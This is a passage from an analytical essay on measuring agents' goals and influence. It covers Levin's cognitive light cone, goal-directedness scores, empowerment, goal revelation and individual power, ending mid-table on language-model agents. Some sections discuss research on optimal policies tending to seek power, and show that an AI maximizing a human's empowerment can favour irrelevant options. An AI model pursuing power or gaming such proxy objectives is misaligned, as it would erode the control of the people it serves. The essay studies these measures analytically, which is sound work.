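The 2019 paper describes the cone in two ways that aren't quite consistent. Its abstract refers to events that an agent can "measure, model, and try to affect", which covers sensing and prediction as well as goals. But the paper also says that humans care about the fate of the Sun, which nobody can regulate.

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) settled on using distances on the diagram to show the size of the goals an agent can represent and work towards. He explicitly excluded how far the agent can sense or act. Buying a telescope therefore doesn't enlarge an astronomer's cone, but adopting the goal of protecting the Earth from asteroids might.

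*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) moves the boundary again, defining the cone by the goal states that a system can "reliably achieve" despite obstacles. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives the example of people who work to stabilize global food prices over the coming century. That goal is inside their cone under the 2022 definition as soon as they pursue it, but under the 2025 definition only if they can be relied on to succeed.

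Pezzulo and Levin also give the cone many dimensions, including the spatial range of an agent's control, its memory, its foresight, the complexity of its goals and the variety of means it has for reaching them. These dimensions need not rise together. A honey bee, for example, can pursue navigational goals over a large area but has little foresight. Using many dimensions is more realistic than using a single shape, but it brings back the control and prediction that the 2022 version left out. It may also make two agents impossible to rank overall, since each can be ahead on a different dimension.

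*Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, by Doctor and colleagues, addresses part of the confusion by distinguishing two cones. The physical light cone contains the states an agent could reach from its present state under the laws of physics. The care light cone contains the states it cares about. Someone who hopes that a lost space probe is still working cares about a state beyond their physical reach. The same person could knock over a dustbin in the street but has no wish to.

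Using two cones separates influence from goals cleanly, but it makes the care cone harder to observe. Doctor and colleagues explain care as what an agent spends energy trying to achieve. An agent may spend no energy on a goal it cannot affect, and its behaviour then gives no sign that it cares. An observer would have to ask the agent, which is possible with people but not with ticks.

### What a computation would need

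Computing a cone from data requires at least a space in which the goals lie, a measure of distance in that space, a way to identify the goals, and a test of whether the system works towards them when disturbed.

A salamander's leg is a clear example, because its cells regrow whatever part is amputated and then stop. The space is the set of possible leg shapes, the distance is how far a shape differs from a complete leg, the goal is the shape at which growth stops, and the disturbance is the amputation. One could also plot the result on Levin's axes, since the goal spans the length of a leg and the work lasts as long as the regrowth, both far beyond the scale of a single cell.

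Choosing a space is harder in general, because Levin wants to include goals outside ordinary space. Cells also "navigate" among patterns of gene activity or chemical states, where distances can't be converted into metres. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* describes such problem spaces as dependent on the observer. Two biologists could therefore agree on all the facts about a tissue and still give it cones of different sizes.

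Levin tests for goals by looking for plasticity, which is reaching the same end from different starting points, and persistence, which is reaching it despite disturbances. A marble in a bowl passes both tests, because it rolls to the bottom from wherever it is released and returns there after a push. In a smooth crater a kilometre wide, the marble would seem to have a far larger goal than a bacterium.

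Levin has two replies to examples of this kind. He grades intelligence by whether a system can temporarily move away from its goal in order to reach it, as a dog does when it walks around a fence to get to food. The marble cannot do this. He would also attribute goals only where doing so improves prediction and control, and gravity is already enough to predict the marble's motion. Both replies are reasonable, but they show that the size of a goal means little until another test has established that the system has one.

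### Cells that build a flag

Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023) present the most detailed simulation of growing goals in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*. They asked whether evolution could turn cells that only keep themselves alive into a tissue that builds and repairs a French flag pattern. In the French flag problem, a standard problem in developmental biology, identical cells must sort themselves into blue, white and red stripes.

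Each cell on a grid contained the same small neural network. The network controlled how much of a signalling chemical the cell passed to its neighbours, and the amount left in the cell determined its colour. The network also controlled the channels between cells and the release of two other substances, which raised or lowered a quantity called "stress". A cell started with 70 units of energy, lost 0.8 at every step and died if it ran out. It gained energy according to how close its stripe was to the correct pattern, so its survival depended on other cells it could not sense directly.

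The networks evolved for 250 generations in populations of 350, and the score was the percentage of cells with the right colour within 100 steps. Over 20 runs, the tissue matched an average of 94.4% of the flag. In a typical run, four cells were wrong and the score was 95.1%, which implies a tissue of 81 cells.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues then turned two columns of the red stripe white at step 110, and the tissue restored the stripe within ten steps, although a few blue cells appeared in the white stripe. When they turned the whole red stripe white, the tissue began to adapt but died by step 200. When they left it alone for 1,000 steps, ten times as long as the tests during its evolution, it kept an average of 87.7% of the pattern. It did less well when the cells started with random colours.

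These are good tests of persistence, and the failures help show its limits. But the tests don't measure the size of the tissue's goal, because the researchers built that in. One of the 11 inputs to each cell's network was the difference between the size of the cell's group and the size of a stripe. The energy supply also rewarded only the flag. The simulation shows that cells with small goals can evolve to maintain a pattern of a given size, and can do so for 1,000 steps even though each cell remembers only the previous step.

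*The scaling of goals via homeostasis*, a 2022 preprint by Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues, examined the role of stress. Only one of ten successful evolved tissues depended on stress, and blocking it lowered that tissue's average score to 67.3%. Three others did better without stress. When the target pattern changed halfway through development, the tissue that depended on stress scored 89.2%, while the other nine averaged 73%. This fits Levin's idea that sharing stress lets cells pursue larger goals, but a single tissue is weak evidence.

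The preprint also measured transfer entropy between the stripes, which peaked at about 450 bits from the middle stripe to the red one. That figure sums the values for every pair of cells, so it counts shared information many times. A stripe of 27 cells with three possible colours can hold at most 43 bits.

The simulated tissues sometimes began to remodel themselves long after they had settled, and real flatworms did something similar. The researchers treated cut worms with a drug that made them regenerate without heads. Of 181 such worms, 22% changed shape again at least four weeks after the cut, some as late as week 18. Of the worms that changed, 61% regained a normal head. If the experiment had ended after four weeks, the headless shape would have looked final. A test under disturbance therefore needs a waiting time, which the definition of the cone doesn't specify.

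### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a number that applies to any organism solving any problem. They compare the average cost of reaching a goal by blind random search with the cost the organism actually incurs:

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

An organism that does no better than chance has a $K$ of 0, and each increase of 1 means it is ten times more efficient. The two searches can be measured in seconds, energy or any other unit, as long as both use the same one.

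Their first case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical signal. It covers 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, in around 100 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, based on measurements of how the cells wander without a signal. The amoeba is 150 to 200 times faster than that, so $K$ is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula for the random walk halves the estimated time and lowers $K$ by 0.3.

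Their second case is a flatworm in water containing barium, which destroys its head. Within 37 days, the worm grows a new head that tolerates barium, and the activity of about 2,700 of its genes changes. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the solution required the right combination of just ten of these genes, which gives about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ possibilities. With 100,000 stem cells each testing one combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take $6 \times 10^{27}$ seconds. The worm took $3.2 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, so $K$ is about 21.

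The worm's $K$ of 21 comes almost entirely from the assumption that ten genes had to change. If only five had to change, the same calculation would give 8.6. If a million different combinations of ten worked equally well, $K$ would fall by about six. The amoeba's random walk, by contrast, is based on observed movement. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that $K$ is only as reliable as the model of blind search, and they consider ten genes a cautious choice. Still, the gap between 2 and 21 can't be read as a difference in intelligence between amoebas and worms.

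$K$ also differs from the cone because it measures how efficiently an agent reaches a goal that the researcher has already specified, and an agent can be very efficient at reaching a tiny goal. If the amoeba's target were ten times further away and it crawled at the same speed, the random walk would take 100 times longer and the crawl ten times longer, so $K$ would rise by 1. It would also rise by 1 if the amoeba crawled ten times faster to the original target.

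Chis-Ciure and Levin's framework has a separate quantity, the horizon $H$, that comes closest to the cone's time axis. It is the number of steps an organism looks ahead, which they estimate as about 1 for the amoeba and 22,000 for the flatworm. The amoeba's figure is the time the signal takes to diffuse across the cell, about 0.33 seconds, divided into steps of 0.3 seconds. The flatworm's is a six-hour phase in the division of its stem cells, divided into steps of one second. Both figures measure how long a process in the organism takes, which is not evidence that anything anticipates the future. Chis-Ciure and Levin call such estimates educated guesses. Both organisms reach goals far beyond these horizons, the amoeba after 100 seconds and the worm after 37 days.

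### Navigation on a changing map

In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) define a goal as a target position in a problem space, and competence as the ability to get there from various starting positions by reducing the remaining error. They add that a learning agent also keeps changing the space itself. An embedding assigns coordinates to complicated data, usually so that similar things are close together. A language model places words this way and adjusts their positions to fit the surrounding text. Similarly, when an animal enters a new place, its hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, forms a new map.

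Hartl and colleagues offer this as a general principle of cognition but give no formula for the size of a goal. Their account provides a space in which to draw the cone, but distances in that space depend on the agent's own map. A traveller who thinks in kilometres would call a city 1,000 kilometres away more distant than a mountain village 100 kilometres away. If the city is two hours away by plane and the village three hours by road, a traveller who thinks in hours would call the village more distant. Learning can change which map an agent uses, so its cone could change size on its own map while it pursued the same goals in the same places. Comparing agents would require a map that belongs to none of them, such as ordinary space and clock time, but that map excludes many of the goals Levin most wants to include.

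### Inferring goals from behaviour

None of these attempts identifies an agent's goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem with a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. The measure is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

The measure starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function $U$ that gives each outcome a score. It then works out how an agent with that goal would behave at every level of skill. For each average score that some behaviour could achieve, it takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the skill. For a single decision, this behaviour has the form:

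$$\pi_\beta(a \mid o) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,\,o]}$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ is what the agent observes, and $\beta$ represents skill. At $\beta = 0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Goal-directedness is how much better the best-fitting $\pi_\beta$ predicts the agent's real behaviour $\pi$ than random guessing does. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions:

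$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a \mid o) - \log_2 \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right]$$

For several decisions, one adds up the terms. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or right. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 1 bit (0.69 nats) for the goal of getting cheese. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.28 bits, and if it moves at random, 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the goal predicts its behaviour equally well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the avoiding mouse's score a minus sign if one wants to tell the two cases apart.

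When nobody knows the goal, one can score the agent's behaviour against a whole class of utility functions and keep the best score. This method might also map a cone, although MacDermott and colleagues don't propose it. One would write a utility function for each distance and delay, such as "the lamp in the next town is lit in a month", score the behaviour against each, and mark the distances and delays where the scores are high.

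This is harder than it sounds because the score doesn't fade with distance as influence does. Suppose an agent turns the faulty lamp on once, when it could have turned it off, and then leaves it alone. If the goal is for the lamp to be lit one step later, the agent scores 1 bit. If the goal is for it to be lit 50 steps later, the chance of success is only 50.0007%, but turning the lamp on is still the better choice, so an agent that always does so also scores 1 bit. The scores are equal because the measure doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function, nor should it, since the units of utility are arbitrary.

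We can separate the delays only if the agent faces choices in which near and distant goals call for different actions. Suppose it can choose between a bulb that lasts a week and one that lasts a year, and always takes the second. It scores 0 for having light tomorrow, because both bulbs provide that, 1 bit for having light in a month, and 0 for having light in two years, when both bulbs will have failed. The 1 bit is good evidence that the agent has a goal a month away. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect, so the 0 at two years does not show that the agent doesn't care about having light then. A map made in this way can therefore only show the part of the care cone inside the physical one.

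### Near goals that look like distant ones

Even with well-chosen options, a distant goal and a near one can produce the same behaviour. The T-maze rats were one case, in which an inborn liking for the cue imitated planning, but the problem is completely general. A far-sighted agent chooses the action with the highest long-term value:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

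Here $r$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent multiplies a reward for each further step of delay. A second agent that cares only about its next reward, but whose reward for each action equals $Q(s,a)$, would rank the actions in the same order in every state. An observer therefore couldn't tell the two agents apart by their behaviour in that environment, however long the record.

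For example, suppose a squirrel can eat a nut now, which is worth 1, or bury it. A nut eaten in winter is worth 3, but only half of buried nuts survive, so burying is worth 1.5 on average. A far-sighted squirrel that wants food buries the nut. So does a short-sighted squirrel that has no idea of winter but gets enjoyment worth 1.5 from burying things. On the goal-directedness measure, both squirrels score 1 bit for wanting food over the whole year and 1 bit for wanting to bury nuts.

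Suppose that an experimenter now makes sure that thieves take every buried nut, and that the squirrels can tell when the thieves are about:

| Buried nuts | Far-sighted squirrel | Short-sighted squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| Half survive | Buries (1.5 against 1) | Buries (1.5 against 1) |
| Thieves take them all | Eats (0 against 1) | Buries (1.5 against 1) |

If both situations occur equally often, the squirrels' scores differ. The far-sighted squirrel still has 1 bit for food but 0 for burying. The short-sighted one has 1 bit for burying and 0.07 for food. The 0.07 reflects failure, because a squirrel that always buries gets slightly less food than one that chooses at random.

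The disturbance works because it breaks the link between the action and its distant result while leaving the action itself unchanged. But a far-sighted squirrel that didn't know about the thieves would keep burying nuts and look short-sighted. After the experiment, a defender of the short-sighted explanation could also say that the first squirrel enjoys burying only when there are no thieves, which fits all the data so far. If the experimenter then provides a box in which every nut survives, the far-sighted explanation predicts that the squirrel will use it, while the short-sighted one needs the added assumption that the squirrel likes boxes. Disturbances can't rule out every short-sighted explanation, but they make those that remain longer and worse at predicting the next experiment.

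### Whether the measurement is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They consider two approaches, inferring goals from behaviour and looking for them in a model's internal states, and find technical and conceptual problems with how each formalizes goals. They propose treating goal-directedness as something that emerges among interacting agents.

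The squirrels support much of their case. The scores depend on which goals the researcher thought to test, how they described the actions, and which situations the data included. Measuring the squirrel's brain activity might help, but someone would still have to decide which pattern counts as wanting food in winter. Levin would probably not object, since he already treats estimates of intelligence as dependent on the observer.

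A measurement can depend on stated choices without being a matter of opinion. A car's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the road or to another car, but anyone who makes the same choice gets the same speed. MacDermott and colleagues likewise define their score relative to a causal model and a set of candidate goals, so two laboratories that use the same model and goals will get the same score. Observers can also be wrong. Someone who believes that the short-sighted squirrel is saving for winter will wrongly expect it to stop burying food when the thieves arrive.

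This answer keeps scores meaningful for a particular agent and set of goals, but it helps less with the cone. Levin wanted to place every possible agent on one diagram, which would require a single list of candidate goals that suits ticks, tissues and people. Nobody has such a list, and adding more distant goals to any such list could enlarge an agent's cone even if the agent hadn't changed.

### Why AI time horizons are not cones

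METR's time horizons for AI models, which had reached about a working week by November 2026, measure how long tasks take a person. A model may finish a week-long task in an hour, and its goal is then only an hour away, so the time horizon can't be used directly as the cone's extent in time.

A more distant goal can also be easier to achieve. Sending a birthday greeting in ten years is a very distant goal for a program, but the task takes a person a minute. Proving a hard theorem by this evening may require more skill than most people ever acquire, though the goal is only hours away. The person who sets the test also chooses the goal, so success shows that the model can pursue a goal it is given, but not how distant a goal it would pursue unprompted.

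A long time horizon is still some evidence of persistence. A task that takes a person a week usually has many stages, and a model that lost track of its aim or could not recover from mistakes would rarely finish. To measure remoteness, evaluators would have to vary the delay but not the difficulty. For example, they could give a model the same short task to carry out now, next week or next year, and offer it an easier reward in the meantime. They could also change the circumstances along the way so that only a model still working towards the original goal would change its plan.

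## Capacity for influence compared with the scale of goals

Examples from finance and medicine suggest that we can't estimate the scale of an agent's goals from its influence, in either direction. This is inconvenient because goals are hard to identify and influence is easier to measure.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and soon rebounded. According to the official investigation, which Euromoney's *Securities trading* summarizes, a mutual fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts as a hedge against losses. The selling spread, and about 8,000 securities lost as much as 15% of their value within minutes. Not everyone in the industry accepted this explanation. If it is right, a program whose task ended once it had sold the contracts moved prices across the market. Measured in bits, its influence could still be small, because the choice of whether to run it carries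 at most 1 bit.

The medical example is a man with the motor neuron disease ALS who had lost all reliable control of his muscles, including those of his eyes. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes how he learned to select letters by raising or lowering the firing rate of neurons near electrodes in his brain. When his spelling was intelligible, he averaged about one character, or 5.2 bits, per minute. He told his carers to raise his head whenever he had visitors, invited his four-year-old son to watch a film, asked for a new bed, and asked to join a barbecue the next day.

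Before the implant, he had no way to express such wishes. Some researchers had suggested that people in this condition lose their intentions, and his messages are evidence against that, at least in his case. Another man with ALS, who can still attempt to speak, communicates at 56 words per minute through the implant described in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. That is roughly 300 times the first man's rate, but his goals are probably not 300 times as large.

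### Empowerment, goal revelation and individual power

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig examined the relationship mathematically in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (November 2026). They wanted to measure how much power people keep when they act through AI systems, so their model has a person and a robot. The person has one of $N$ possible goals and acts for $T$ steps. The robot does not know which goal the person has. It follows a fixed rule and counts as part of the person's environment. The person and robot together produce a trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of states starting from $s$.

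The first quantity is the person's empowerment, in a form that allows for feedback:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max I(A_{1:T} \to \xi \mid s)$$

The arrow denotes directed information, and the maximum is over every way of choosing actions in response to what has happened so far. Lucas and Precup trace the feedback form to 2011 work by Capdepuy. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, by Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, develops a related version.

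This definition counts the whole trajectory, while the 2005 definition counts only its end. For the faulty lamp, the older definition gives 0.531 bits at every horizon, while this one gives 0.531 bits per step, or 5.31 bits over ten steps. In a world without chance, this measure is the logarithm of the number of different trajectories the person can produce.

Goal revelation is how much an observer learns about the person's goal $G$ by watching the trajectory:

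$$\text{Rev}(s) = I(G;\,\xi \mid s) = H(G) - H(G \mid \xi, s)$$

If the observer initially considers all $N$ goals equally likely, revelation is at most $\log_2 N$ bits. It is zero if the person behaves the same way whatever their goal.

Individual power measures how well the person could attain each possible goal. It comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, who criticize empowerment for having no clear connection to attaining goals. Let $C(s,g)$ be the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they pursued it, multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ for each step it takes. Individual power, written here as $J$, is:

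$$J(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from several requirements. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power, and a person's power in two independent situations must add up. The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much reliability matters. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits of individual power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, they have 1 bit when $\zeta$ is 1, and 0 bits when it is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour.

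The probabilities $C(s,g)$ describe how the person would actually behave, including their mistakes, so adding options can reduce their power. Suppose someone is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discount, their power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options, when they choose correctly 53% of the time. With 1,000 options, they choose correctly only 2% of the time, and their power falls to −1.4 bits. Empowerment rises from 4.2 to 10 bits over the same range, because it is calculated as if the person never made mistakes.

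### The chain of bounds

The main theorem in *Goal Revelation* puts four quantities in order:

$$B(s) \;\le\; \text{Rev}(s) \;\le\; I(A_{1:T} \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s)$$

$B(s)$ is a floor that depends only on individual power and the number of goals. The link between the floor and revelation comes from Fano's inequality, a standard theorem that limits how uncertain someone can be about a thing they usually guess correctly. The argument runs as follows:

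1. An observer watches the trajectory and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came true. This requires that no trajectory satisfies two goals at once.
2. On average, the guess is right with a probability of at least $2^{J(s)}/N$, so it is wrong with a probability of at most $e = 1 - 2^{J(s)}/N$.
3. By Fano's inequality, the observer's remaining uncertainty about the goal is at most $h(e) + e\log_2(N-1)$ bits, where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $e$.
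4. Subtracting this from the initial uncertainty gives the floor:

$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1)$$

If $e$ is at least as high as the error rate of random guessing, the floor is zero. With four goals, each attainable 90% of the time, and $\zeta = 1$, the floor is 1.37 bits. The amount actually revealed can be higher. If every failed attempt leaves the person where they started, an observer learns the goal 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.8 bits.

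A theorem that James Massey proved for channels with feedback links revelation to directed information. The goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't reveal more about the goal than the actions contribute. Revelation is less than directed information only when the goal doesn't fully explain the actions, as when someone chooses at random between two equally good routes. The two are equal for a person who always responds to the same goal and history in the same way.

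The simpler theorem that processing a signal cannot add information would not be enough here, because people react to what happens. Suppose the trajectory is a single coin toss, and the person cheers if the coin shows their favourite side. An observer learns nothing about which side that is from the coin alone, but can identify it by also seeing whether the person cheers.

The last link needs no separate theorem. Empowerment is the maximum over all possible behaviours, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

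In the chain, the floor is no higher than empowerment, but individual power can be higher than empowerment. Someone who might want the faulty lamp lit or dark can attain either goal 90% of the time. When $\zeta = 1$, their individual power is $\log_2 1.8 = 0.85$ bits, while their empowerment and the floor are both 0.531 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that this order holds for any perfectly rational person who makes one choice, when every outcome is a possible goal and $\zeta = 1$.

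### Four doors and a control panel

None of the links works in reverse. For example, a person stands in a hall with four doors, makes one choice, and wants to enter one particular room out of four.

In the first version, the doors are locked, but the hall has a control panel with $2^{20}$ (about a million) settings, none of which affects the rooms. The person can choose any setting, so they have 20 bits of empowerment. But they want to enter a room, so they try its door, find it locked and stay in the hall. Their trajectory is therefore the same for all four goals.

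In the second version, there is no panel and each door leads to the expected room. In the third, someone has secretly rewired the doors so that each opens onto a different wrong room. An observer who knows about the rewiring can still work out the person's goal from the room they end up in.

| What the hall contains | Empowerment in bits | Goal revelation in bits | Floor in bits | Goals attained |
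|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked doors and a panel | 20 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Four working doors | 2 | 2 | 2 | All |
| Four rewired doors | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that both kinds of failure are general. In their version of the panel, a person has seven switches that affect no goal and three steps in which to act, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. Four working doors give 3.7 bits over the same three steps, since the person can choose when to go through as well as which door to use. A robot designed to maximize the person's empowerment would therefore choose the panel, and the gap grows without limit as the number of switches increases.

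The result for the rewired doors depends on the person not knowing about the rewiring. Someone who learned the new layout would still have 2 bits of empowerment, but would attain every goal by picking the door to the right room. Empowerment therefore correctly describes what the person could do with practice, while individual power describes what they would achieve now.

A scrambled keyboard is an example of the same problem. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) point out that shuffling the keys preserves the information passing from keypresses to text but makes typing harder. They therefore added a term for how much the current situation determines the user's commands, assuming that people act more randomly when an interface confuses them. They tested the combined score on 540,000 examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games, and found an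 average rank correlation with success of 0.43. In each of the five domains, the interface with the highest score was also the most successful, so the score was better at finding the best interface than at ranking the rest.

*Goal Revelation* also provides a floor that researchers can estimate from records of people using a system, even when goals overlap. It compares $\bar P$, how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, with $\bar K/N$, how often an average trajectory would satisfy a goal picked at random:

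$$\text{Rev}(s) \;\ge\; \bar P \log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}$$

For four doors that open 90% of the time and otherwise leave the person in the hall, this gives 1.50 bits. For the rewired doors, it gives 0.42 bits, because an observer who knows that people never reach the room they want can rule out the room they entered as their goal. A positive value is therefore good only if people succeed more often than chance. The records must also include each person's goal, and the result depends on the list of goals.

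### How often the measures agree

The hall is an extreme case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, the person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted.

The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Average individual power was 1.228 bits, again more than empowerment.

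Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and the floor and revelation did so in 41.8%. Individual power ranks these states in the same order as the floor, so it would also agree with revelation in 41.8%. Both rates are well above the 2% expected from two unrelated rankings of 50 states, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement to a coin flip. Disagreements were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for revelation.

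The rank correlations imply that empowerment and individual power put a random pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time. Agreement was weaker in environments with more actions and outcomes. These environments also contained nothing like the irrelevant panel or the rewired doors, either of which could eliminate the agreement. For a real interface, the correlation therefore depends on how much of what a person can change is relevant to their possible goals.

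### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, where a goal is a reward function $R$ that gives each state a number. $V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent could expect to collect from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$ per step. Power is the average over many reward functions:

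$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If it can choose one of two rooms and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With four rooms, its power is 4/5.

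Like empowerment, this definition depends on what the agent can bring about, but it weights the outcomes by how much they would matter to a range of possible agents with different goals. The researcher chooses that range, and the choice can reverse the ranking of the panel in the hall and the four doors. If every setting of the panel has its own random reward, the panel gives a power of 0.999999, more than the doors do. If only the rooms carry rewards, the panel gives 0 and the doors give 4/5.

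Turner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and note that a dead end has the most power if it is the only rewarding state. They therefore look for comparisons that hold for most reward functions. If the options in one state include a copy of the options in another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under at least half of all ways of reassigning the rewards among the states. This allows comparison of two states without knowing the agent's goals, but only when their options match in this way.

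Power also assumes that the agent acts optimally, so the rewired doors score the same 4/5 as the working ones. Turner and colleagues note that this assumption can give strange results, since by the same reasoning anyone has the power to win the lottery by picking the right ticket. They offer a variant that uses the agent's actual way of pursuing each goal. A person who doesn't know about the rewiring then scores 0.4, below the 0.5 they would get by choosing doors at random.

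Turner and colleagues also criticize empowerment for ignoring intermediate states. Suppose two restaurants each offer two starters and two main courses, but in one of them the starter determines the main course. The 2005 definition gives 1 bit after one course and 1 bit after two in both restaurants, although the unrestricted one offers twice as many meals. Turner and colleagues suggest counting whole trajectories instead, as the feedback form does, which gives 1 bit for the restricted restaurant and 2 bits for the other.

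### Inferring goals from influence

The chain does support one inference from influence to goals. Empowerment limits how much a person's behaviour can reveal about their goals, so someone with 2 bits of empowerment can reveal at most 2 bits about their goals within the window, however many goals they have. The man with ALS had almost no empowerment before his implant, so his behaviour revealed almost nothing about his wishes. High influence doesn't tell us about a person's goals either, since the panel gives a person 20 bits of empowerment without affecting their goals.

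The number of different behaviours that the goals produce also limits what an observer can learn about them. If a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, watching the agent gives at most 1 bit of information about which goal it has. Near and distant goals can produce the same behaviour, as they did for the two squirrels before the thieves came.

None of these measures shows how far away a goal is in space or time. Suppose the agent chooses among four sealed instructions instead of four doors, and a bank will carry out the chosen one on another continent in a hundred years. If the window is long enough and there is no discount, empowerment, revelation and individual power are all still 2 bits. If the window ends before then, these goals don't count as attained.

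Discounting lowers the score when goals are further in the future. If a person is certain to attain any of four goals after 100 steps, a discount of 0.99 per step reduces each $C(s,g)$ to 0.37, and individual power falls from 2 bits to 0.55 bits when $\zeta = 1$. A person with more distant goals would therefore seem less powerful, although those goals would count as larger under the cognitive light cone.

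One possible remedy is to sort the candidate goals by distance and date and calculate individual power separately for each group, without a discount. This would show how far away in space and time a person could attain things they might want. It would still not measure the care cone, which contains only what an agent cares about, because individual power is designed not to depend on which of the candidate goals a person holds. Two people with the same abilities in the same situation would get identical results, even if one cared only about lunch and the other about the next century.

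## Why empowerment lacks a definite value for language-model agents

The lamp has two states, and its agent has three actions and a fixed time step, so everyone who applies the definition gets 0.531 bits. A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps by producing text and calling tools, such as a web search or a program that sends email. Its design doesn't settle what counts as one action, one state or one step, and different choices can change its empowerment by thousands of bits. Most research on these agents concerns how to train and run them, so the bit counts below are calculated from the definition of empowerment rather than taken from published measurements.

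### A note that nobody else reads

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries up to $\log_2 100{,}000 = 16.6$ bits. Suppose an agent can save a note of 1,000 tokens in a private file and read it back later. The file returns exactly what the agent wrote, so every possible note is a different outcome:

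$$\mathcal{E} \ge 1{,}000 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16{,}600 \text{ bits}$$

The result is the same whether the outcome is defined as the file's state or as what the agent later observes. Nobody else opens the file, so the agent has changed nothing that anyone cares about.

If the same agent could also approve or reject a new medicine, its empowerment would rise by 1 bit. Taking that decision away would lower its empowerment by 0.006%, while shortening the longest possible note by one token would lower it by almost 17 times as much.

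The control panel in the hall with four doors had the same flaw, but that example was contrived. Agents that work for a long time commonly save notes. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps everything it needs in files, because its working text is repeatedly cleared.

### What counts as an action

Researchers describe the same agent's actions at several levels. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for finding which parts of an agent's behaviour led to its success. Some methods treat each token as an action, while others treat the whole response in a turn as a single action, as *AgentRL* (2025) does. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates text meant for a reader from commands that use a tool or change the environment, and lets one command stand for a series of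 smaller ones. Zhang warns that tokens, tool calls, memory operations and messages are not interchangeable units.

Most tokens a language-model agent generates never reach the environment. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested small models in four environments and found that commands made up between 2.6% and 15.3% of the tokens, while the rest was reasoning. In one test on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, commands made up about 4% of the tokens.

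Suppose, then, that a response of 200 tokens contains a command of 8 tokens, which selects one of four moves. Empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of choices, but that number depends on what one counts:

| What counts as an action | Number of choices | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each token of the response | $100{,}000^{200}$ | 3,322 |
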